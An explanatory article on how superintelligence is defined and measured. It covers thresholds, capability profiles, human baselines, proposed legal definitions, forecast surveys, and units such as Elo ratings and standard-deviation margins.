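# Superintelligence as a region of capability: where it begins, how it could be measured, and whether it is narrow or broad

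## Capability, tasks and the comparison with humans

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to reading another person's mood. Writers often call it artificial superintelligence (ASI) and place it above artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. No existing system meets this definition of superintelligence, but many already outperform every human at some task. People who write about AI disagree over how large that lead must be, and how many tasks it must cover, for a system to count as superintelligent.

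### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later talk of a singularity to this paper.

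The argument depends on only one of the activities, machine design. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, uses the term "seed AI" for a system that programs AI well enough to set off such a process. The site notes that a seed AI might not have to be generally intelligent at the start.

The definition most often quoted today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The earlier *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) was more specific about the humans. It compared the intellect with "the best human brains" and required it to be much smarter than them in nearly all fields, among them social skills, scientific creativity and general wisdom. Bostrom added that companies and the scientific community do not qualify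 because, although they do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

The requirement that a superintelligence outperform humans in "all" or "many" domains excludes narrow superhuman systems. Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom's warnings about AI, explained that a definition needs this requirement because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. A chess engine, for example, beats every human at chess but cannot answer a letter, and making it stronger would only improve its chess. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for the same reason.

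### How current systems get their abilities

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units. Their developers set the strengths of the connections by training rather than by hand. The training has two main stages.

In pretraining, developers feed a network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjust its connections so that it predicts the material better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model a broad base of information. In reinforcement learning, developers then let the model attempt tasks and adjust it to make rewarded outputs more likely and penalised outputs less likely. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in fields such as mathematics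 and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

Both descriptions follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The difference between the stages is relevant to whether AI abilities grow evenly, because pretraining covers every subject in the data at once, while automatic checks exist for only some subjects.

As of late 2026, AI does work that used to occupy teams of specialists. Genewein and colleagues list examples that include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They consider current models superhuman in many respects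 but not yet general enough to be AGI, which they define as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

### Tasks, scores and human baselines

A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as winning a game, answering a question or repairing a program. A score is a number that records how well a system did, such as the share of questions it got right. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers give different systems the same test. One example is MMLU, a set of examination questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Leading models score over 90% on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

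Such a figure can mislead in at least two ways. The model may have been trained on the test questions, a problem called data contamination, in which case the score partly reflects memory. One label may also cover tasks of very different difficulty. The Report cites a 2024 study by Myung and colleagues in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A benchmark with nine American questions for every Ethiopian one would have given those models an overall score of about 72%, which would have hidden the gap between the two countries.

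Researchers also can't tell from a score of 90% how the model compares with people. For that, they need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people, under stated conditions, on the same tasks. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives the full 15 points for human baselines only if a benchmark reports human performance and explains how its makers obtained the figure. The scheme also calls for the makers to say whether the people were average or expert. A figure without an explanation earns 10 points, and a passing mention of human performance earns 5.

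Early claims that language models had overtaken people often rested on weak human baselines. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a paper on natural-language understanding, found such claims inadequately grounded and recommended that researchers state how many people answered each question, what training and guidelines they received, and how their answers were combined into one human score.

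The way researchers combine people's answers into a human baseline can change whether a system counts as superhuman. Suppose three people each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. If researchers average the three scores, the baseline is 80%. If they take the majority answer to each question, the baseline rises to about 90% (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896), because the group is wrong only when at least two people are wrong on the same question. A system that scores 85% is superhuman by the first method and subhuman by the second.

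### From scores to a capability profile

A capability profile lists a system's scores on a set of tasks or abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for making one. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. Researchers would test a system on private tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The profile would then show the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty.

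Comparing a system with a sample of adults works well when the system is near the middle of the human range, but it is harder to use for superintelligence. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties matches almost anyone in the sample, but a sample of a few thousand ordinary adults will almost certainly not include a chess grandmaster or a leading mathematician. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. They mention a stricter test, which requires the system to reach the sample's maximum on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

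*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems. The systems differed in overall level but had broadly similar relative strengths and weaknesses. Language, social cognition and semantic memory (general knowledge) were among the strongest abilities, while action planning and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest.

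A weak ability can matter a lot because most real work draws on several abilities at once. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives an example in which a system has levels (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities and a task requires levels (0, 4, 1, 0). The paper predicts that the system will fail, because the task requires level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2. The system exceeds the requirements on the other three abilities, but this does not make up for the shortfall.

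### Superintelligence as a region

We can treat each task as an axis running from poor scores to excellent ones. With two tasks, a system's profile is a point on a plane, and with three it is a point in three-dimensional space. The same arithmetic works for five hundred tasks, though nobody can draw the result. We can also mark the best score any human has achieved on each axis. The marks will belong to different people, so no single person has ever matched them all.

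Superintelligence is then the region of this space where a system is beyond the human mark on nearly every axis. "Nearly" is necessary, if only because some tasks have a ceiling. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. Two systems can both be well inside the region even if one is a much better scientist and the other a much better diplomat.

Let *s* be a system's score on a task and *h* the human score it is compared with. A system is in the region if *s* ≥ *h* + *m* on at least *k* of *n* tasks. Anyone who uses the definition has to choose the tasks, the people whose scores set *h*, the margin *m* and the number *k*.

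Three hypothetical systems show how much depends on those choices. The scores below are scaled so that the best human gets 100 on every task.

| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 800 | 105 | 180 |
| Mathematical proof | 0 | 103 | 190 |
| Software repair | 0 | 104 | 170 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0 | 102 | 160 |
| Negotiation | 0 | 106 | 80 |
| Average | 160 | 104 | 156 |

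System A is a chess engine. System B is slightly better than the best human at every task. System C is far better than the best human at four tasks but worse at negotiation. Which of them is superintelligent?

| Rule | Systems that qualify |
|---|---|
| Above 100 on at least one task | A, B and C |
| Above 100 on all five tasks | B |
| 150 or more on at least four tasks | C |
| Average of 150 or more | A and C |
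| 150 or more on all five tasks | none |

The five rules give five different answers from the same measurements. Some are plainly worse than others. Averaging would count a chess engine that can do nothing else as superintelligent, because one enormous score makes up for four zeros. The common scale encourages this mistake, since nothing guarantees that fifty points in chess and fifty points in diagnosis are equal amounts of anything. It is harder to choose between "above 100 on all five" and "150 or more on at least four". The first reflects "virtually all" but neglects "far outperforms". The second does the reverse, and it excludes B even though B has no weakness at all.

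The result also depends on which people the systems are compared with. Suppose the median adult scores 50 on each task and sets the mark instead of the best human. C is then above the mark even at negotiation. B is only a few points ahead of the champions but more than 50 points ahead of the median adult on every task, so it passes a test of "at least 50 points above the mark on all five", which no system passed when the best human set the mark.

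The list of tasks matters just as much. Without negotiation, C is far ahead on every remaining axis. If negotiation is split into bargaining and persuasion, and C is behind on both, C leads on four tasks of six instead of four of five. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines rival definitions of AGI, makes this objection to performance-based definitions in general, arguing that they require no breadth beyond the chosen task set. It also gives the strongest reply, which is that if a system produces expert-grade output across a wide span of paid work, demanding further proof of generality can look like a metaphysical objection to an obvious practical fact. This reply is strong when the list of tasks is long and varied, but very weak for a list of five.

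### Where the boundary lies, and how systems cross it

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives two reasons why there is no single "human level" for an AI to reach. People differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of cognitive work. Intelligence also has many dimensions, which may be correlated quite differently in AI than in people, so a system could be far beyond humans on some and well below them on others.

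These reasons raise separate questions about superintelligence. Because people's abilities vary, it is unclear where to put the boundary, and setting it is partly a matter of choosing which people to compare AI with, by what margin it must exceed them, and on how many tasks. Whether AI systems reach human levels on a few tasks at a time or on nearly all of them together is a factual question about how AI develops, which a definition cannot settle.

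The answer to the factual question determines how much the definition matters. Imagine that AI passes the best human on the five tasks in 2000, 2026, 2028, 2031 and 2050. Someone who counts a lead on any one task dates superintelligence to 2000, someone who requires four tasks dates it to 2031, and someone who requires all five dates it to 2050. Under that last rule the weakest ability sets the date, and by then the system has had decades to pull ahead on the others. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online series on Bostrom's book, similarly argues that if "human-level" AI means a machine at least as good as a human at every skill, the first one would in practice be much better at many of them.

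Suppose instead that the crossings come in 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031 and 2031. The three rules now give 2029, 2031 and 2031, so the choice of definition changes the date by at most two years instead of fifty. The rule of four tasks gives 2031 in both histories, so a forecaster who reported only that date would leave out whether people first had three decades of machines that surpassed humans at only some tasks, or almost no warning.

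## Where the threshold of superintelligence is placed

Few definitions of superintelligence specify everything needed to apply them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that even "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort the comparison allows. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim to have built AGI is neither true nor false until it comes with a set of tasks, the frequency of each task, a measure of performance, and a resource budget covering computing power, memory, practice, elapsed time and outside tools.

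### The choices inside a definition

Definitions differ widely in which humans they use as a benchmark. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI. Their benchmarks range from "a typical human" to the best professionals in each field.

Some definitions set the threshold by economic effect rather than by comparison with humans. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A mediocre product could in principle meet that test if it had no competitors.

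A definition also has to specify the tools, time and money that the human and the machine may each use. An accountant with a spreadsheet is a much stronger baseline than one with a pencil, and an expert who loses to a machine over an hour may beat it over a month. A machine can also often get a better answer, at greater cost, by making thousands of attempts.

"Virtually all" also leaves open how many exceptions are allowed. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, allows none. It defines an AI as superhuman if it outperforms a human player in at least one game, does no worse than that player in any other, and never plays below average in the judgement of experts. This definition is very strict about breadth but requires hardly any margin, so a system that beat people only at chess and equalled them at everything else would qualify.

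If a definition does allow exceptions, whether a system qualifies depends on how people count tasks. Suppose a system must beat humans on 95% of tasks, and it beats them at everything except negotiation. The system passes if negotiation makes up 4% of the tasks but fails if it makes up 6%. Majumdar proves more generally that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. This is most worrying for systems close to the threshold. Moving one percentage point of the mix can add at most one point to the share of tasks a system fails, so a system that fails on only 0.1% of tasks would then fail on at most 1.1%, well below the 5% allowed.

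### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024), one of the most cited frameworks, rates a system separately on performance (how well it does) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers). *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives the performance thresholds.

| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | none |
| 1 | Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
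| 2 | Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | better than 100% of humans |

Both narrow and general systems can be at level 5. Morris and colleagues list AlphaFold, AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish as narrow systems at that level. They reserve the name "artificial superintelligence" for level 5 systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and they list no examples of these.

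Lassiter and Bent report Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the framework treats generality as all or nothing. A system that covers forty fields out of fifty has no obvious place in it. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses a version of the table with a middle column for systems that are broad but not fully general. This helps, but the number of fields a system must cover to count as broad is still unspecified.

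The top level, Level 5, also doesn't measure how far a system exceeds the best humans. Percentiles stop at 100, so a system that barely beats the world's best mathematician gets the same rating as one that could do a century of mathematics in an afternoon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids this by measuring a system's lead over the best humans in multiples of the gap between them and the median professional. Level 5 also compares the system with individual people, so a machine could be better than every engineer and still be unable to design an airliner, which takes thousands of engineers.

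### Google DeepMind's expert collective

Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, put the threshold much higher in June 2026. They define ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. One reason is that a single ASI might consist of millions of copies running in parallel, so a comparison with one person would be hard to interpret. They define a group's performance as the best it could hypothetically achieve, whether through its most brilliant member or a team of the ideal size.

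Genewein and colleagues give the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. They compare a group of this size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably outperform the group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 20,000 members, the system would have to surpass 200,000 person-years of expert work in about a year.

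The rule limits people to 2010 technology because human ability grows with better tools, textbooks and education, and AI is one of those tools. If the rule compared an AI with people who could use any technology, every advance in AI would also raise the standard that AI had to meet. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task, so nothing could count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough for the group to build an ASI.

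Because the group has 2010 technology, the baseline is superhuman in some fields and human in others. By 2010 anyone could download a chess program that played better than the world champion, so the group would play chess at the level of those programs. Go programs at that time were no better than good amateurs, so the group would have to rely on its human players.

Nobody could assemble the group, because it would require thousands of experts with no knowledge of anything published since 2010. Anyone applying the definition would have to estimate what such a group could do, perhaps from what real research fields have achieved in a decade.

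Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which needs no date. Under this definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They rejected it for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one, because people might keep finding ways to improve an AI's work long after it had surpassed them. Chess gives some support to this. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but in 2005 people working with chess programs could still beat the strongest programs playing alone. Second, the name could wrongly suggest that people would no longer have a role. Even if they could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, they would still have to direct it towards results that people find useful and worthwhile.

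Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, following the Legg–Hutter measure (an average of performance over all computable tasks). They care less about exactly where the threshold for ASI lies than about keeping a clear gap between AGI and ASI. They accept that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and ASI.

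### A rule with numbers

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to write a rule that a tester could apply. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. Chojecki's scale runs from fixed automation at level 0 to superintelligence at level 5.

The tester sorts tasks into families, such as software repair or planning, and gives them to the AI and to teams of experts under the same conditions. For each family, let *a* be the AI's average score, *h* the experts' average score and *e* the standard error of the difference, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The margin is

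*m* = (*a* − *h*) / *e*

The AI is superhuman in a family if *m* is at least equal to a cut-off, which Chojecki suggests setting at 2. Coverage is the share of families in which the AI is superhuman, and a superintelligence needs coverage of at least 95%.

Dividing by the standard error makes *m* a measure of how sure the tester can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose the AI averages 0.81, the experts average 0.80, and the differences on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 25 tasks, *e* is 0.01 and *m* is 1, so the AI does not count as superhuman. With 100 tasks, *e* falls to 0.005 and *m* rises to 2, so it does. With 10,000 tasks, a lead of 0.001 would be enough. A rule closer to "far outperforms" would also set a minimum for *a* − *h*.

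Chojecki's full condition requires the AI to reach the cut-off in every family, which implies coverage of 100% rather than 95%. Chojecki says the lower figure remains only as a reminder. Under this condition, if experts already got perfect scores in even one family, no AI could qualify as superintelligent.

Level 5 also requires the system to improve itself without its gains tailing off in most families, keep adding new tools, and deliver work at a competitive price. These conditions are different from being better than people, so an AI that outclassed every team of experts but never changed again would not reach Level 5.

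### Definitions in law

Two uses of the word reached Washington within a week of each other in September 2026, and they have almost nothing in common.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would prohibit superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to draw a line at one type of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law.

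"Most fields" is a lower bar than "virtually all", and the description does not specify which humans the AI must surpass. A prosecutor could argue that the leading models of 2026 already qualify if the comparison is with ordinary adults, but they do not if it is with the best experts in each field. This ambiguity could be serious because people who recklessly breach some of the bill's provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The part about disempowering humanity does not depend on breadth, so a system that could only design pathogens might meet it.

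The bill also has a numerical threshold, but for a wider category. It would pause work on "advanced" AI, which generally means any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The new department's secretary would adjust that figure every year. Sarma and colleagues explain that such limits are appealing because officials can observe computing power more easily than ability. They also call the limits crude, since the same amount of computing can produce systems of different ability and developers can design around the number.

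President Trump's executive order of September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the term for all AI and directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, the stated reason is that today's leading systems go well beyond what people had in mind when they coined the older term.

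The order does not specify how capable a system must be to count as "Super Intelligence". For now, the term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This definition includes email spam filters. Only Congress can adopt a new legal definition. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose one, but did not specify whether the proposal would be public.

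### Hard cases

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Keep the Future Human similarly says that a superintelligence's advantage over collective human expertise could be in generality, quality, speed or some other measure.

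Most of the definitions above were written with quality in mind, and they give mixed results on other cases.

| Case | Levels of AGI, level 5 (general) | Genewein and colleagues | Chojecki | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | no | no | no | no |
| Expert-level AI, 1,000 times human speed | only on timed tasks | with enough copies | only on timed tasks | unclear |
| A million copies of a median-level AI | no | no | no | unclear |
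| Better than anyone, at an absurd price | yes | yes | no | yes |

AlphaGo is the easiest case, because every definition that requires breadth excludes it. Whether it counts even as a narrow superhuman system depends on what "outperform" means. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but lost one of the five games, so a rule that requires the AI to win every time would have excluded it.

The fast expert is harder to classify. It does no better on an untimed examination than the experts it matches. But in a week it can do about nineteen years of thinking, which on many problems will produce a better answer than any person could reach in that time. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, whether the same program qualifies depends on how many computers it has. One copy does 1,000 years of expert work in a year, so it would need 200 years to match 20,000 experts working for ten years. Two hundred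 copies could do that work in one year, if it divides neatly and no copy has to wait for an experiment to finish.

A million copies of a median-level AI would do a million years of work in a year, five times as much as the same group of experts does in ten. But quantity replaces skill only on some tasks. Suppose each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, the attempts are independent, and a correct answer is easy to recognise. A million attempts will then produce about a hundred solutions, but they will produce none if each copy has no chance of solving the problem.

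Voting among copies of one model helps less than voting among people, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If every copy answers the same 80% of questions correctly, the majority also gets 80%. A million copies might therefore be superhuman at searching documents or testing software but very poor at advanced mathematics. Such a system could count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but only if it vastly outperformed existing organisations across many general fields, which the number of copies alone doesn't guarantee.

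In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, well above the average for paid online workers. Running it cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person could solve one for about $5. Morris and colleagues' levels and Genewein and colleagues' definition set no limit on price, so a system this expensive would count as superintelligent if it had enough breadth and ability. Chojecki's rule would exclude it because the rule requires a competitive price.

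Requiring superintelligence to be affordable probably changes its arrival date less than requiring it to be broad. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs 600 times too much would become competitive within five years, since its cost would fall by a factor of at least 4⁵, or 1,024. An affordability requirement would then make the arrival date a few years later.

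### How wording changes forecasts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The survey also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median date for full automation was 2116.

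The second date makes little sense next to the first, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so the delay is hard to explain by Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. Much of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from the wording. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of short, separate pieces of work, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and judges.

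Neither question is exactly about superintelligence. "Every task" is stricter than "virtually all", since a single exception would delay the date, but "better" is weaker than "far better". The term "high-level machine intelligence" also causes confusion. Sarma and colleagues note that an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom used it for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar.

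Between surveys a year apart, the two medians also moved earlier, from 2060 to 2047 and from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The newer date is earlier than 2047 partly because the forecasters had seen more recent progress, and partly because a forecasting site needs criteria that somebody can check, which tend to describe something narrower and easier than what people usually mean by AGI. Forecasts also differ in what they count as arrival. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may not disagree, because the first is predicting when a system will exist and the second what will happen after people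 adopt it.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one of its kind. Its answers reflect what researchers thought before the advances of the following three years. A newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, published its first results in November 2025. It asked about more specific events, including whether, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics). A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

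## How far above humans a system is

Measuring whether a system "far outperforms" humans requires a unit that still works after the system has beaten everyone. Percentiles stop at 100, and points on one test are not comparable with points on another. Researchers have instead tried to measure the margin by the differences between people, game results, the time and money people would need, and the computing power behind a model.

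### Twice the gap between the best and the median

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of when AI will reach a series of milestones, uses the gap between the best humans and the median professional as its unit. It defines an ASI as a system that exceeds the best humans by twice that gap at virtually all cognitive tasks.

To compare the two leads, the project converts both into standard deviations, a measure of how spread out a population is. On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the middle, and about 1 in 740 is more than three above it. The conversion has three steps:

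1. Imagine drawing people without end from the process that produced the real professionals, for instance by sampling from parallel Earths.
2. Find the AI's percentile *p* in this endless population.
3. Find how many standard deviations above the middle of a normal curve a person at percentile *p* would be. Call this number *s*.

The system is an ASI at a task when

*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × (*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional))

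The median professional has an *s* of zero, so the threshold is three times the best human's *s*. If the best human is 1 in 10,000, they are about 3.7 standard deviations above the median, and an ASI has to be about 11.2 above it. On a normal curve, about 1 person in 3 × 10²⁸ is that far above the median. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever been born, so it would take more than 10¹⁷ times that many to produce one.

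| Rarity of the best human | *s*(best human) | *s* needed for ASI | Rarity at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 11.2 | 1 in 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁵ |

The threshold therefore depends on how many people do the work. It would be much higher for a profession with a million members than for one with a thousand, even if the work were equally hard. The AI Futures Project noticed this problem, so its general definition of ASI replaces the actual median professional with the median we would see if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job. This changes only the median, so the rarity of the best human would still depend on how many people actually take up the work.

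A harder problem is that nobody can observe *p* at these levels. We can count how many real people are better than a given engineer. Beyond the best of them, we have to assume how quickly people become rarer as ability increases, and the answer at 11 standard deviations depends almost entirely on that assumption. Human biology may not produce such people at all. No number of parallel Earths is likely to contain a person who multiplies ten-digit numbers as fast as a pocket calculator. In that case the calculator's percentile is 100 and its *s* is infinite, so the formula, like percentiles, cannot rank it against a faster calculator.

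A number of standard deviations also doesn't measure how much more a system could achieve. For AI research, the project's model adds the assumption that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the "research taste" of a median one, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. It also assumes that each further increase of the same number of standard deviations multiplies taste by 3.7 again, until taste nears a ceiling. A system at three times the top researcher's *s* would then have about 50 times (3.7³) the median researcher's taste. Surveys can test this pattern among living researchers, but nobody knows whether it holds at nine standard deviations.

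### Elo ratings

Games offer a unit that does not depend on imaginary people. In the Elo system, used in chess and Go, the difference *d* between two players' ratings predicts the share of points the stronger one will win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. The scale continues past the best human because programs can play each other. DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739, a later version called AlphaGo Master at 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. The gap between the last two predicts that Zero would win 87% of their games, and it won 89 of 100. Elo differences can therefore predict results well even at levels where no human can play competitively.

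Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882 is the highest any human has reached, and the strongest programs are rated roughly 3,600. With that rating gap, Carlsen would be expected to score one or two points in a hundred games against them. The comparison is approximate because the programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs.

We can also apply the rule of twice the gap to these ratings. A typical grandmaster is rated about 2,500, so Carlsen's lead is 382 points and the threshold for superintelligent chess is 2,882 + 764 = 3,646, about where the best programs are now. If we compare him with a club player rated 1,500 instead, the threshold rises to 5,646. Probably no program could ever reach that rating, because a perfect game of chess is thought to end in a draw, and a player that can always draw limits how far ahead anyone else can be rated. Whether the best programs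 are close to superintelligence at chess or will probably never reach it therefore depends on who counts as the median player.

Elo also represents strength as a single number, so a player is expected to beat anyone rated far lower. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program rated far above every professional, using a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to beat KataGo. An Elo rating is based on results against the opponents a system has met, and a new kind of opponent may do far better than the rating predicts.

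### Time, cost and computing power

Most work has no opponent or score, but we can still compare how much time or money a system and a human would need to get the same result. Google DeepMind's definition, for example, requires an ASI to beat a huge group of experts in perhaps a tenth of the time. Ratios of time and cost are easy to understand and apply to any job that people can eventually finish, but they are undefined for a result that no amount of human work would produce.

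The research organisation METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human's work, that the system can complete at a set success rate. The AI Futures Project interprets this horizon as the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person. Under this interpretation, a system that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so two such systems would have the same time horizon even if one was far better.

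Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead turned to coding uplift in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that the uplift was 2 in August 2026 and guessed that it would reach about 20 when AI could fully replace the engineers. He also estimated that the uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

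Uplift has no built-in maximum, but people are bad at estimating it. Engineers at Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Another approach measures a system's inputs instead of its performance. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in training methods, so a method that halves the computing power needed for the same result doubles effective compute. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that ten times as much effective compute moves an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a human profession.

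Greenblatt also considered measuring by rank, with each tenfold increase moving an AI into a top fraction of the profession 20 times smaller. The two measures nearly agree in the middle of the range, where going from the top 1 in 10 to the top 1 in 200 is a gain of 1.3 standard deviations. Going from the top 1 in 10,000 to the top 1 in 200,000 is a gain of only 0.7. Greenblatt preferred standard deviations because ranks seemed to understate progress near the top of the human range and beyond it.

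If the gain of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute continued to hold, an AI that equalled a 1-in-10,000 expert would need about 1.6 million times more effective compute to reach the threshold for ASI. If the best human were instead 1 in a million, an AI that equalled that person would need about 80 million times more. These figures extrapolate a guess about human professionals far beyond any human, so their main use is to show how much the estimate depends on the reference group, which here changes the multiple by a factor of about 50.

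### How wide the human range is

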